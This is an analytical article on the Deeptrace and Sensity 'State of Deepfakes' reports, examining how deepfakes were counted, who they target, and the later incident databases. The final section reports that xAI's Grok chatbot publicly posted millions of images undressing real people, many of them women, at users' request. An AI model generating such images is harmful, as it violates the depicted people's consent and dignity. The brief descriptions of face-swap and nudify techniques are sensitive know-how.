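# The Deeptrace and Sensity "State of Deepfakes" reports

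## Deepfakes, Deeptrace and the 2019 report

The *State of Deepfakes* reports are studies of AI-made fake media by an Amsterdam company called Deeptrace in 2018 and 2019 and Sensity since 2020. The 2019 edition is still the most quoted. In it, Ajder, Patrini and colleagues (2019) counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and classed 96% of them as pornographic. They also wrote about the trade in deepfake tools, about fraud, and about political crises in Gabon and Malaysia. On those subjects they relied on individual cases rather than a count, and the cases did not always support the claims at the front of the report.

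### What a deepfake was in 2019

A deepfake is a video, image or audio recording of a person made or altered with machine learning. The word comes from a Reddit user called "deepfakes", who on 2 November 2017 opened a forum for pornographic videos in which software had put the faces of famous actresses onto other women's bodies. Samantha Cole, a reporter at Vice's technology site Motherboard, wrote the first in-depth article about it that December. Her reporting helped push Reddit and Twitter to act against non-consensual pornography, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *After DeepNude, ideas for more conscientious coverage of synthetic media* (2019). Reddit closed the forum on 7 February 2018, but the software remained available. Members had already built FakeApp, a program for people who could not code, and the founder's source code passed to volunteers on GitHub, a site where programmers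 share their work. By July 2019 one face-swap project there had about 20,000 "stars", the site's mark of approval, about as many as some industrial software.

Almost all of these early deepfakes were face swaps, videos in which one person's face replaces another's. The *Snapshot Paper* (2019), a British government advisory paper on deepfakes and audiovisual disinformation, describes how the technique worked. The maker first collects footage of both people, cuts it into frames and crops each frame to the face. The maker then uses these pictures to train two autoencoders. An autoencoder is a neural network with an encoder, which compresses a picture of a face into a code, and a decoder, which rebuilds the picture from that code. The two networks share one encoder but have separate decoders, so the code represents both faces in the same way. To put a celebrity's face on a performer, the maker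 encodes a frame of the performer and rebuilds it with the celebrity's decoder, which produces the celebrity's face with the performer's expression. Finally, the maker fits the new face back into every frame at the right angle, the step that caused most of the visible errors.

In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, one network produces an image and a second judges whether it looks real, and each improves by competing with the other. In 2019 GANs were best known for generating faces of people who did not exist. Ajder and colleagues called GANs the most popular technique for synthetic media and charted the number of research papers that mentioned them, which rose from 3 in 2014 to 932 in 2018. They offered the chart as an indirect sign of progress, but it was a very indirect one for face swaps, which relied mainly on autoencoders.

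DeepNude, which went online on 23 June 2019, was an early nudify tool, software that turns a picture of a clothed person into a fake nude. Users only had to supply a photo, and each picture took 30 seconds. The makers had trained it only on images of women, so it did not work on pictures of men. The free version covered the result with a large watermark, and a $50 licence reduced that to a small label reading "fake". Four days after the launch Cole published a critical article, and the surge in visitors took the site offline in less than a day. The makers withdrew the app. "We don't want to make money this way," they wrote, as quoted in the BBC's *App that can remove women's clothes from images shut down*. In July they put it up for sale at $30,000 and found a buyer.

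Ajder and colleagues also took their figures for DeepNude's audience, 545,162 visits and 95,464 active users in June, from the sale listing, so these are the seller's own numbers. Withdrawing the app achieved little, because other people repackaged it and shared it through torrent sites and code repositories. Two new websites also offered what they called an improved version, at prices from $1 a photo to $20 for a month's unlimited use.

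### The company and its reports

Giorgio Patrini, Deeptrace's founder and chief executive, came from academic machine learning. He took his doctorate at the Australian National University and then worked as a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, according to DLD's speaker profile, *Giorgio Patrini*. The 2019 report's lead author was Henry Ajder, and Francesco Cavalli and Laurence Cullen were co-authors. The company sold technology for detecting deepfakes and monitoring them online, so its staff had a reason to look for deepfakes when few others were doing so systematically. It also had a commercial interest in public alarm, which is a reason to treat the report's warnings with more caution than its counts.

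Patrini's own early worry was geopolitical. He published the essay *Commoditisation of AI, digital forgery and the end of trust* in March 2018, before the company's founding, which the World Economic Forum's *Sensity.ai* dates to late that year. The essay opens with an imagined scenario in which a video shows Kim Jong-un demanding a nuclear strike. Intelligence officers cannot tell whether the video is genuine, the US president orders a preventive attack, and a war begins.

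The new name was in use by October 2020, when Ajder, Patrini and Cavalli (2020), in *Automating Image Abuse*, described Sensity as "formerly known as Deeptrace". The main publications up to 2026 are these:

- 2018: *The State of Deepfakes: Reality Under Attack*
- September 2019: *The State of Deepfakes: Landscape, Threats, and Impact*
- October 2020: *Automating Image Abuse: Deepfake Bots on Telegram*
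- 2024: *The State of Deepfakes 2024*
- 2026: *The Role of Deepfakes in Cognitive Warfare: A Case Study from the Ukraine Battlefront*

Sensity also calls the Ukraine study a "State of Deepfakes report" in *Targeted Cognitive Effects Across the Narrative Kill Chain*, a page on its own site. Reports with this name do not necessarily use the same method. The company drew on anonymised data from its clients for the 2024 edition, according to a news story on Nordot.

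### The debate in 2019

Cavalli described the old fear about deepfakes as "one fake video of a president" in an interview for Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien's *Deepfakes of frontline Ukrainian soldiers aim to undermine morale* (2026). That fear was at its height in 2019. The Times ran a headline about deepfakes threatening "the world order". The law professors Danielle Citron and Robert Chesney had imagined a forged video of a politician committing a crime, released just before polling day. The House Intelligence Committee held a hearing in June, and about a week before the report came out, US senators Marco Rubio and Mark Warner wrote to 11 social media companies about the danger to the coming presidential election.

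In August, Axios' *Why the deepfakes threat is shallow* (2019) reported that security experts thought deepfakes gave propagandists little that simpler disinformation did not. The *Snapshot Paper*, published in September, found no convincing deepfake of a politician that could distort public discourse. One of the few political deepfakes to have caused any confusion was a Belgian party's spoof from May 2018, which showed Donald Trump urging Belgium to leave the Paris climate agreement. Some viewers took it seriously, and the party had to explain it.

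Others objected that the argument was about the wrong victims. Cole made the point in Vice's *Deepfakes were created as a way to own women's bodies*. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor who led the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, told HuffPost in June 2019 that the harm to women "is happening now" and that people had almost forgotten what the technology started out as. Citron shared this concern and also worried about elections. HuffPost's reporters spoke to six women whose faces strangers had put into pornography. One of them, a 28-year-old in Texas whom they called Kate, found out when a colleague showed her the video at work. Another was a 24-year-old Canadian. Someone posted a link to her YouTube channel on a deepfake forum and requested a sex video, and one appeared four days later.

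The case of Rana Ayyub, an Indian investigative journalist, fits neither side of this argument. In the spring of 2018 she publicly condemned a political party's response to the rape of a young girl. The next day fake tweets in her name began to circulate, followed by a deepfake pornographic video, which spread alongside her phone number. She told HuffPost that she had censored herself since. The video was both pornography and a political attack, but a tally that sorts videos by whether they are pornographic would record it only as pornography.

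The claim that women were the main targets of deepfakes predated Deeptrace's report of 7 October 2019, which quantified it with the 96% figure.

### Tools, fraud and fake profiles

Ajder and colleagues found 20 online communities where people made deepfakes and taught others how. Most were on deepfake pornography websites or on general forums such as Reddit, 4chan and 8chan. Thirteen disclosed their membership, which totalled 95,791. They described these members as "non-unique" because one person may have joined several communities. The total also excludes the seven communities that didn't disclose their membership. It is a rough measure of interest and doesn't show how many people were making videos.

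Someone without the skill to make a deepfake could buy one. *The State of Deepfakes* described websites that made them to order, some for as little as $2.99 a video. One required 250 photos of the target and two days of processing. Individual creators advertised on ordinary freelance marketplaces, charging around $30 for a face-swap video and $10 for every 50 words in a cloned voice. HuffPost had found similar prices a few months earlier, when a man who claimed to be among the first makers of deepfake pornography was asking $15 to $40 a video. But Ajder told Croft for *From Porn to Scams, Deepfakes Are Becoming a Big Racket* (2019) that most deepfakes were not yet good enough to fool most people.

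The evidence on fraud was thinner. In the best-known case, criminals telephoned the head of a British energy firm in March 2019, imitated the voice of his boss at the German parent company, and persuaded him to send $243,000 to a supposed supplier in Hungary. The story came from the firm's insurer, Euler Hermes, which said the callers had used synthetic audio. Nobody released a recording, and a good human mimic would explain the call just as well. Ajder and colleagues acknowledged that there was "no concrete evidence" that the audio in voice frauds in general was synthetic. Yet in their closing remarks they stated without qualification that deepfakes were giving cybercriminals sophisticated new capabilities.

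The 2019 "State of Deepfakes" report had stronger evidence for two fake social media profiles, because their pictures could be examined. "Maisy Kinsley", supposedly a Bloomberg journalist, connected with more than 195 people on LinkedIn and, on Twitter, followed investors who were betting against Tesla's shares. Several of these investors said the account had tried to get personal information from them. "Katie Jones", supposedly a researcher at a Washington think tank, had only 52 connections, but some worked in government, and experts believed that a foreign intelligence service was behind the account. Both portraits had visual flaws typical of computer-generated faces. Neither was a face swap, since no real person's face was involved.

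"The State of Deepfakes" reported no malicious deepfakes in American politics. Its two main examples were shallowfakes, footage that misleads through ordinary editing or false context, without AI. In May 2019 someone slowed down a recording of Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, until she sounded drunk, and the clip got over 2.2 million views in 48 hours on one Facebook page. In November 2018 the White House press secretary shared a sped-up clip in which the CNN reporter Jim Acosta seemed to strike at an intern's arm. The political deepfakes the report described were satire or art, such as the BuzzFeed video in which Barack Obama appears to warn viewers about deepfakes.

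### Gabon and Malaysia

"The State of Deepfakes" uses a case from Gabon to illustrate the role of deepfakes in a political crisis. Ali Bongo, the president, had been out of the country for medical treatment since October 2018, and some people said that he was dead. In December the vice-president announced that Bongo had suffered a stroke. The government then released a video of him giving the traditional New Year's address. His eyes and jaw seemed to move out of sync, and he blinked about 13 times in two minutes, less than half the normal rate. Bruno Ben Moubamba, a politician who had twice run against Bongo, argued that the video was a deepfake. A week after its release, soldiers attempted an unsuccessful coup, citing the video's oddness as proof that something was wrong with the president.

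Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist, told Mother Jones for *The Bizarre and Terrifying Case of the “Deepfake” Video* (2019) that something in the footage did not look right, but he would not give a verdict. Marc Ona Essangui, a Gabonese activist critical of the government's account, believed that the man in it was Bongo and that a stroke could explain his appearance. Later forensic analysis found no sign of manipulation, and Bongo went on to appear in public. MIT's teaching page *Deepfakes have shaken governments abroad* attributes his appearance in the video to make-up, poor health and cosmetic surgery.

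The Malaysian case began in June 2019 with a sex tape that allegedly showed Azmin Ali, the minister of economic affairs, with a male aide to a rival minister. Sex between men is a crime in Malaysia, and politicians there have gone to prison for it. The aide said the tape was real, and the police arrested him. Azmin and his supporters, including the prime minister, called it a deepfake made to ruin his career. International experts found no trace of manipulation. In mid-August, when Ajder and colleagues last checked, it was still unclear whether Azmin would face charges.

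In his foreword, Patrini called the two stories "landmark cases" and perhaps the strongest indication that deepfakes were "already destabilizing political processes". He did not mention that experts had not found a deepfake in either, which he and his co-authors reported ten pages later. The company had already told Mother Jones in March that it did not believe the Gabon video was a deepfake, though it could not be certain.

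Readers who stopped at the foreword came away with the wrong idea. In *'Deepfake' technology sees dramatic rise* (2019), DW reported that the technology was "creating real-world political crises". City A.M. was more careful in *Number of deepfake videos online almost doubles*, citing a BBC report that the deepfake allegations in Gabon and Malaysia had turned out to be false. Even this slightly overstates the evidence, because failing to find manipulation does not prove a video genuine. The Gabonese president's stroke and later public appearances make it much more likely that his video was genuine, but there was no similar outside evidence for the Malaysian tape.

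The remaining claim is about suspicion, and Ajder expressed it better than the foreword did. He told MIT Technology Review for *The biggest threat of deepfakes isn’t the deepfakes themselves* (2019) that the more tangible threat for now was that "the idea of deepfakes can be invoked to make the real appear fake". The Malaysian case shows how useful that idea can be to a politician in trouble, whether or not the tape is real. The Gabon case is harder to interpret. Rumours about Bongo's health had circulated for months before the video appeared, and the soldiers complained that he looked unwell, which he probably was. Talk of a deepfake may have hastened the coup, but nobody has shown that it caused it.

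Sam Gregory of Witness, a group that helps people document human rights abuses, said that activists in Brazil already feared the police would dismiss genuine footage of officers killing civilians as fake.

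## How the 96% figure was counted

Deeptrace counted deepfake videos in June and July 2019, and Ajder and colleagues explained the method in a five-page appendix. They searched dedicated deepfake sites, large general pornography sites and ordinary video platforms, using a different method for each. Pornography made up 96% of the videos they found on these sites, but in the foreword Patrini presents the figure as a share of "the total deepfake videos online".

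### The search

To find dedicated deepfake sites, the team searched Google for "deepfake porn portal" and "deepfake porn website". They also followed links from deepfake forums, which led to sites that had not appeared in the Google results. This produced nine sites with 13,254 videos. Two of the nine had some videos that might have been shallowfakes, which are made without AI. Neither site explained how its videos were made, and one hid part of its content behind a paywall. The team could not determine whether the videos were shallowfakes, so they included all of them in the count.

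For general pornography, Deeptrace searched each of the ten sites with the most traffic for "deepfake" or "deepfakes" and recorded the number of results. One site had blocked the search term, but the team found several deepfakes there by hand. Eight of the ten sites hosted deepfakes, 802 videos in all. A keyword search finds only videos labelled as deepfakes, and creators don't always label them, as CNN pointed out.

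Searching YouTube for "deepfake" brought up too many videos that discussed deepfakes, so the team counted the output of channels that published mainly deepfakes. Vimeo, LiveLeak and Dailymotion had far fewer, so a keyword search was enough. The team then checked by hand that every video from these four platforms contained a deepfake or something in that style. They left out Reddit because almost all the deepfakes posted there were hosted on YouTube.

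### The arithmetic

The dedicated sites had 13,254 videos and the general pornography sites had 802, for a total of 14,056. The full count was 14,678, so pornography made up 95.8%. The other 622 videos included satire, film scenes with a different actor's face, and political deepfakes.

The percentage is sensitive to how many non-pornographic videos the team missed. If they overlooked *m* of these and no pornography, the true share was 14,056 / (14,678 + *m*). About 940 missed videos would lower it to 90%, about 2,900 to 80%, and about 13,400 to 50%. Missing 940 is quite plausible. Patrini told VICE that the 14 YouTube channels the company analysed had fewer than 500 videos between them, and anyone who posted a single deepfake on an ordinary channel fell outside the search. For the share to be 50%, the team would have to have found fewer than one in twenty of the non-pornographic deepfakes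 that existed. Missed pornography would raise the share, to 97.8% if Deeptrace had overlooked only pornographic videos, and as many of them as it found.

The two doubtful sites affect the total more than the percentage. Patrini also told VICE that the company had analysed 7,144 videos on the five largest pornographic sites, excluding the doubtful two. If those were all the videos on the five sites, the other four, including both doubtful ones, held 6,110 videos, or more than 40% of the count. Leaving out all four would lower the pornographic share only to 93%. Ajder and colleagues also don't mention removing duplicates, so a video that appeared on three sites may have been counted three times.

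The count gives every video the same weight, regardless of how many people watched it. The team recorded 134 million views on four of the dedicated sites but published no total for YouTube, so the share of the deepfake audience that was watching pornography is unknown.

### What the search left out

The counting rules were looser for pornography than for everything else. Any video on a dedicated deepfake pornography site counted, and a video on a general pornography site counted if it came up in a search. A video on YouTube had to come from a specialist channel and then pass inspection. The team also searched Google for deepfake pornography sites but describes no equivalent search for sites with other deepfakes. These differences raise the pornographic share, though probably by only a few percentage points.

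Other omissions could have moved the figure in either direction. The count did not cover Facebook, Twitter or private messages, where people might share joke face swaps or sexual fakes of classmates. It covered only the English-language web, even though the company saw signs of strong interest in China and South Korea. Ajder said in IEEE Spectrum's *World's First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web* that the team had largely skipped the dark web. The count also included only videos, so it missed the fake nude photographs that tools such as DeepNude produced.

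The team didn't measure consent either. Patrini's foreword describes the 96% as "non-consensual deepfake pornography", but the appendix includes no step for checking whether anyone had agreed to appear. When a video puts a famous actress's face on a pornographic performer, the actress almost certainly did not consent, and the performer may not have either. The 2019 report does not discuss the performers' consent.

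### Who appeared in the videos

Ajder and colleagues wrote that deepfake pornography "exclusively targets and harms women". On the five pornographic sites they analysed, all the people in the deepfakes were women, 99% worked in entertainment, and a quarter were South Korean K-pop singers. On the YouTube channels, 61% of the people were men, and 12% were politicians.

To get these figures, the team collected the names of the people in the videos. They found some in the code of the web pages. For the rest, they used language software to pick out names from the video titles and corrected the results by hand. They then looked up each name in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, to find the person's gender, nationality and profession. They chose Wikidata partly because it could match misspelled names in titles to well-known people.

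Wikidata is much less likely to have an entry for a private individual. The 99% therefore describes people the team could identify, and it doesn't show that ordinary women were safe. In 2019, a Quartz reporter found one user of a deepfake forum offering to pay for a video of "a woman friend of mine" and another asking for one of his "high school sweetheart". Such made-to-order videos may never have reached a public site.

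Later research suggests that both percentages were slightly too high. In *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace*, Han, Li and colleagues (2024) studied the largest dedicated site, which opened in February 2018. Deeptrace gave the same month for the oldest site in its count, so MrDeepFakes was probably among the nine. The researchers looked up the 1,942 most frequently depicted people using search engines, news stories and social media, rather than relying on a database, and found that 95.3% were women. MrDeepFakes claimed to allow only celebrities, and its rules required, for example, 100,000 followers on Instagram or 200,000 on TikTok. But 271 people, or 14%, fell far below these thresholds, and 29 had no online presence that the researchers could find. Two users had posted more than 300 videos of 38 Guatemalan newsreaders, most of whom had hardly any following.

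Timmerman, Mehta and colleagues (2023), in *Studying the Online Deepfake Community*, examined an earlier stage of production on the same site. Members shared "facesets", collections of pictures of one person's face for training the software. Of the 455 people in these collections, 31% were men. The community was therefore interested in men as well as women, but the share of men in the finished pornography may have differed, since members could also use the facesets for other videos.

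### Criticism of company research

IEEE Spectrum asked several academics about the 2019 report. Hany Farid, the forensics specialist who had examined the Gabon video, thought little in it would surprise experts but saw "a lot of value in trying to understand the deepfake landscape". Siwei Lyu, a forensics researcher at the State University of New York at Buffalo, said it gathered facts researchers already knew, which was useful for lawmakers. But Lyu and Siddharth Garg of New York University wanted the next study to be led by a university and peer-reviewed, instead of funded by a private company. Lyu suggested that the US National Science Foundation pay for it.

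Their concern is reasonable, especially about the total, which Deeptrace had a commercial reason to want to be large and growing fast. It is less clear what the company stood to gain from the 96% figure, which if anything made the political threat that Patrini emphasised look smaller.

The company also published enough of its method for outsiders to find the weaknesses described above, but they could not repeat the count because Deeptrace withheld the names of the sites. Ajder and colleagues explained that naming them would publicise services that were "legally ambiguous" or plainly unethical. University researchers have since made similar decisions. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) hid the names of two of the three websites they studied, but they released their data and code and offered to identify the sites to other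 researchers on request. Deeptrace could at least have published a separate count for each unnamed site, which would have shown how much the doubtful two contributed.

For some time there were few other sources to cite. Deeptrace, by then renamed Sensity, said in Google News Initiative's *The public face of deepfake detection* that it was the only company able to gather concrete data in 2019. *Behind the Deepfake* (2024), a paper on a British survey, still described the evidence on deepfake creation as limited to news and industry reports.

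That overlooked the work of Timmerman and colleagues, which was close to what Lyu and Garg had asked for. Garg was a co-author, the National Science Foundation supported it, and a peer-reviewed journal published it in 2023. The researchers found that 98.5% of the demand in MrDeepFakes' marketplace was for non-consensual pornography. A figure close to 100% was to be expected, however, because the forum they chose was attached to a pornography site. Although peer-reviewed, the study measured one community rather than the whole internet, and the researchers did not claim otherwise.

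### Later counts

Deeptrace's first count, in December 2018, found 7,964 videos. Ajder and colleagues called the increase to 14,678 "almost 100%", but it was 84%. According to Quartz, the company used "roughly the same sources" both times, so this is the most reliable comparison in the series.

The company's count reached 49,081 in June 2020, as The Hindu reported, and 85,047 that December. Sensity published the December figure in a guide to its detection product and said the number of videos was "roughly doubling every six months". Over the two years from December 2018, the average doubling time was closer to seven months. More importantly, the search had probably changed. By then Sensity's platform could monitor more than 500 sources, while the 2019 count had covered nine dedicated sites, ten general pornography sites and four video platforms. Some of the newly counted videos may have been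 old ones that the company could not have found earlier.

Citing Sensity, New Zealand's Classification Office puts the share of deepfakes that were still non-consensual pornography at the end of 2020 at 90 to 95%, with women in about 90% of the videos. In *Deepfakes*, an article for Discover magazine, Walter reports Patrini's estimate that 99% or more of the videos his company found were still face swaps. But pornographic deepfakes were no longer so concentrated on dedicated sites. According to Sensity's figures for 2020, which InsideHook took from a WIRED story, up to 1,000 deepfakes a month were uploaded to leading pornography sites, more than the 802 Deeptrace had found on such sites in total a year earlier. Uploads may have risen steeply, or the 2019 keyword search may have missed many videos.

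In 2023 Security Hero, an unrelated company, published a report with almost the same title, *2023 State of Deepfakes*. Euronews (2023) described its authors as analysts for a website that aims to protect people from identity fraud. They put the number of deepfake videos online at 95,820, 98% of them pornographic, and said that 99% of the people in the pornography were women. They examined 85 channels and more than 100 websites. According to FactCheckNI, a Northern Irish fact-checking service, the method resembled Deeptrace's. Security Hero's authors also reported a 550% increase since 2019, which they could only get by using Deeptrace's 14,678 as the starting point.

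Sensity's and Security Hero's figures should not be plotted on one graph. If the number of videos had kept doubling every six months after December 2020, it would have reached about 2.7 million by June 2023 and 5.4 million by that December. But Security Hero's total was only 13% higher than Sensity's from almost three years earlier, so either growth had nearly stopped or the companies were counting different things.

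WIRED's *Deepfake Porn Is Out of Control* (2023) reported an anonymous researcher's count of 244,625 videos on 35 sites that hosted deepfake pornography, two and a half times Security Hero's figure for the entire internet. The two largest sites had 44,000 videos each. Uploads were still growing, with 113,000 videos in the first nine months of 2023 compared with 73,000 in all of 2022. The count excluded social media, private sharing, photographs and another 300 general pornography sites where the researcher had found some deepfakes.

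Even this count doesn't fit the earlier series. Subtracting the uploads of 2022 and 2023 leaves about 59,000 videos from before 2022, yet Sensity had reported 85,047 by the end of 2020. Sites may have closed or deleted videos, and the two lists of sites were surely different. Both sets of figures show that there was a lot of deepfake pornography and that the amount was increasing, but they don't provide a reliable growth rate over several years.

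### University studies of sites and software

Measurements of a single site are easier to interpret because researchers can work through all of its public pages. In November 2023, Han and colleagues collected the details of 42,986 videos on MrDeepFakes without downloading the videos. That was almost three times as many as Deeptrace had found across all sites in 2019. The MrDeepFakes videos had more than 1.5 billion views in total.

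By then people could also make a deepfake without replacing a face in an existing video. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) studied image generators that users had adapted to produce pictures of a particular person. The usual technique, low-rank adaptation, adds a small set of trainable numbers to a model and leaves the rest unchanged. It can take as few as 20 photographs and 15 minutes on a good home computer. On Civitai, a site for sharing such models, the researchers found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity", which users had downloaded almost 15 million times. One model depicted a person with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

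Hawkins and colleagues also arrived at a figure of 96%, but theirs is the share of models of real people that depicted women. They labelled a smaller sample from Civitai and a second site, Hugging Face, by hand, identified 2,083 such models and judged gender from the names. They didn't generate any images, so they could not tell what share of the output was pornographic. Only 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "sexy" and far fewer had "nude", but Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, which gave creators a reason to avoid such words. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) analysed 4,847 requests for new models and images on Civitai and found that those for deepfakes disproportionately concerned female celebrities. In May 2025 Civitai announced that it would remove all models of real people, according to an update to Hawkins, Russell and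 Mittelstadt's *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* (2025).

MrDeepFakes closed the same month, after a service provider cut it off and a week after the US House of Representatives passed a bill against non-consensual intimate imagery. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro then tracked deepfake posting on three other websites up to the end of September. They used activity in ordinary pornographic sections to estimate how much deepfake activity there would have been without the bill and the closure. Actual activity stayed at or above that estimate on all three sites.

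One of these sites was a general pornography forum with a deepfake section that only registered users could see. Google searches for deepfake pornography sites could easily miss a hidden section like this. Over the forum's lifetime, 12,151 people had posted there 104,418 times, compared with 1,880 people who posted 48,734 times on MrDeepFakes. The totals are not directly comparable, because many of the forum's posts contained pictures rather than videos. A count limited to dedicated sites would have shown a sharp fall in May 2025, when MrDeepFakes disappeared, even though people kept posting elsewhere.

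## What other kinds of evidence show

Counts of websites miss what people share in chat groups or never share. Sensity and others have also studied a single service, a company's client data, news stories and the experiences of victims. Their results differ widely. In one company's database, sexual material made up a fifth of deepfake incidents in 2025, but probably almost nine-tenths of the files behind incidents in early 2026.

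### A nudify bot on Telegram

In October 2020 Sensity published an investigation of a bot on the messaging app Telegram that turned photos of clothed women into fake nudes. The bot probably used an open-source version of DeepNude. The software ran on external servers, so users needed only a phone to send a photo and get the fake back after a short wait. The service was free, but users could pay 100 roubles (about $1.50) for 12 "premium coins" to remove the watermark and skip the queue.

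Ajder and colleagues found that users had shared 104,852 fake nudes by the end of July 2020 on the two busiest of the seven channels that had formed around the bot. The report's summary gives this figure as "approximately 104,852 women", which assumes that each image showed a different woman. If users had shared an average of three pictures of each woman, there would have been about 35,000 women. But the count left out images that users kept or passed on privately, and the researchers thought the true number of victims was probably much higher. The count of public images is reliable, but the number of women could be well below or well above it.

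The report's more important finding was that most of these women seemed to be private individuals. In a poll on the bot's main channel, 70% of respondents said they used it on private individuals and 16% on celebrities. The poll had opened 12 days after the bot's launch in July 2019 and was still open when Sensity investigated. Respondents chose whether to take part, and nobody could check their answers. The 70% is also not a share of images, because a person who had made one picture counted as much as a person who had made a thousand. The researchers also looked at the pictures on the channels, and most of the originals seemed to come from social media or private messages, which fits the poll, though they published no tally. A few of the pictures appeared to show minors.

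This differed from 2019, when 99% of the people Deeptrace could identify in deepfake pornography worked in entertainment. Much of the difference comes from the tools. One seller of face-swap videos in 2019 required 250 photos of the target, which are easy to find for an actress but hard to find for a neighbour, while the bot needed only one. The bot also worked only on images of women, so the report cannot show whether users would have targeted men too. The report covers a single bot, and 70% of the bot's users said in another poll that they were from Russia or other former Soviet countries, so it also cannot show how common such abuse was elsewhere.

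### Data from Sensity's clients

The client data behind "The State of Deepfakes 2024" covered 2023 and the first half of 2024. Politicians made up nearly 40% of the targets, celebrities nearly 30% and businesses nearly 20%, according to Nordot. About 35% of deepfake scams concerned trading, and retail and gambling accounted for around 15% each.

In 2019 only 12% of the people in the YouTube deepfakes that Deeptrace analysed were politicians, but the difference between the 2019 and 2024 figures doesn't show that makers of deepfakes had turned to politics. Clients bring a detection company the problems they pay it to solve. Sensity's *Deepfake Threat Landscape* lists state-backed groups, cybercriminals, fraudsters, fake news outlets and hacktivists as threats. Someone who makes fake nudes of a classmate belongs to none of these groups, and the classmate is unlikely to be a Sensity client. The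 2024 percentages may help a bank or an election authority decide what to prepare for, but they are weak evidence about deepfakes in general.

Sensity has also published research on its clients' suppliers. In 2022 it judged the vast majority of ten widely used identity-check vendors highly vulnerable to deepfakes, according to Biometric Update's *Sensity alleges biometric onboarding providers downplaying deepfake threat*. Sensity sells a defence against such attacks.

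### Russian videos about Ukraine

Sensity's 2026 report is a case study of Russian deepfakes about the war in Ukraine. The company says it came from a year's work "alongside the intelligence community inside and outside Ukraine". Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien reported that Sensity found more than 1,000 similar videos on social media and identified a "core dataset" of 60 that had been manipulated with AI. Many showed soldiers in despair or criticising their commanders. The videos in this batch typically appeared first on TikTok or Telegram, posted by new or anonymous accounts. Once they attracted attention, they spread to larger platforms, and pro-Russian bloggers and news sites picked them up.

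It is unclear how many of the thousand videos were fake. Ukrinform's *Russia expands AI disinformation into cognitive warfare* reports that Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation, a government body, described all of them as synthetic. The article does not mention the 60. But if Sensity examined only the 60 closely, the larger number measures how widely a type of video had spread, not how many deepfakes there were. Sensity's online summary does not explain how the company searched for videos or decided which to include in the core dataset.

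The summary explains that the company grouped the videos by message, such as grievance against commanders or surrender as a sensible choice, and by intended audience (Ukrainian troops, the Ukrainian public and people in the West). Sensity wrote that the videos aimed at troops were meant to "engineer sustained cognitive fatigue". Sorting videos this way can reveal which messages recur, but showing that soldiers became more tired or less trusting after watching them would require evidence from the soldiers.

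There is independent evidence that Russian sources use such material. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, found that in June 2026 these sources began posting large numbers of AI-altered videos that showed flags raised in places Russian forces had not captured. Real war footage can also be wrongly labelled as fake. Researchers led by John Twomey at University College Cork studied Twitter posts about deepfakes in the war, and much of the misinformation they found came from people calling real footage fake, according to Lero, an Irish research centre. A list of deepfakes checked only by the company selling the detector therefore needs an independent check.

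### Incident databases

Resemble AI, an American company that sells both AI voices and deepfake detection, keeps a database of deepfake incidents reported in the news. For 2025, it grouped 3,253 news stories into 1,567 incidents. Resemble AI's *The 2025 Deepfake Threat Report* (2026) lists 311 of these, or 20%, as involving non-consensual intimate imagery or child sexual abuse material. For 81% of all 1,567 incidents, the company found coverage in only one outlet.

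It is difficult to tell which stories describe the same incident, and Resemble AI's earlier totals suggest that the company had not always grouped them correctly. Its *Q3 2025 Deepfake Report* (2025) gave 2,031 "unique incidents" for one quarter, more than the later total for the whole year, so the quarterly figure probably included many stories about the same events. Its *Q2 2025 Deepfake Incident Report* (2025) gave the number of publicly reported incidents as 487 on one page and 226 on another.

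Some of the figures are also based on fewer incidents than they appear to be. The third-quarter report stated that women were targeted 4.5 times as often as men, but that ratio compares 45 incidents with 10. The accompanying percentages imply that the company had sorted only about 130 of its 2,031 incidents by gender.

Other databases use different rules for including incidents. IdentifAI, another detection company, analysed 10,000 incidents from 2020 to 2026. Biometric Update's *Deepfakes are a weapon of mass manipulation* reports that political manipulation accounted for 24.6% of them and financial fraud for 20.1%. According to SecurityBrief UK, IdentifAI accepted cases from English-language news and from social media posts that explicitly mentioned synthetic media, and used a language model to sort them. The United States had 46.9% of the incidents, but a search in English would put it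 near the top even if deepfakes were equally common everywhere.

Researchers can also choose the topic in advance. Gibson (2026), in *Surge in election-related deepfakes*, reported that the company Surfshark found 235 incidents in 46 countries, 87 of them in the United States. Surfshark collected only election deepfakes that had been in the news, so its figures can help compare countries or years, but they can't show how much of the deepfake problem is political.

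All databases of this kind depend on what journalists consider news. The news site Cybernews searched Resemble AI's database for serving US officials and found 156 incidents over two years, 90 of them involving Donald Trump, according to TechRadar. But in its second-quarter report, Resemble AI cited the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, which had found more than 35,000 instances of deepfake content depicting 26 members of Congress. News outlets cover fake videos of the president but would never report most of those 35,000 items.

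Fraud against companies can also go unreported, because the victims have reasons to keep quiet. Resemble AI found only 15 publicly reported corporate cases in the first half of 2026, and 14 of them had appeared in a single publication.

### Counting Grok's images

Findings for the same half-year depend heavily on whether attacks or files are counted. Resemble AI identified 821 attacks from 1,760 news reports, according to Tom's Guide's *Researchers tracked 821 deepfake attacks*. Of these, 137, or 17%, involved non-consensual sexual imagery of adults or children. The 821 attacks together involved about 3.46 million files, and 87% of the files that Resemble AI could count and link to a particular tool came from Grok, xAI's chatbot. The article's headline linked Grok to most of the attacks, which does not follow from its share of files.

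Most of the Grok files probably came from one episode. In late December 2025, users of Musk's social network X began asking Grok's account to undress people in photographs or put them in bikinis, and the account posted the results publicly. Requests surged after Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine, according to Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) in the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*.

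Not all of these images were sexual. The reporters ran a sample of 525,000 through two AI models, one to detect women and the other to detect sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women.

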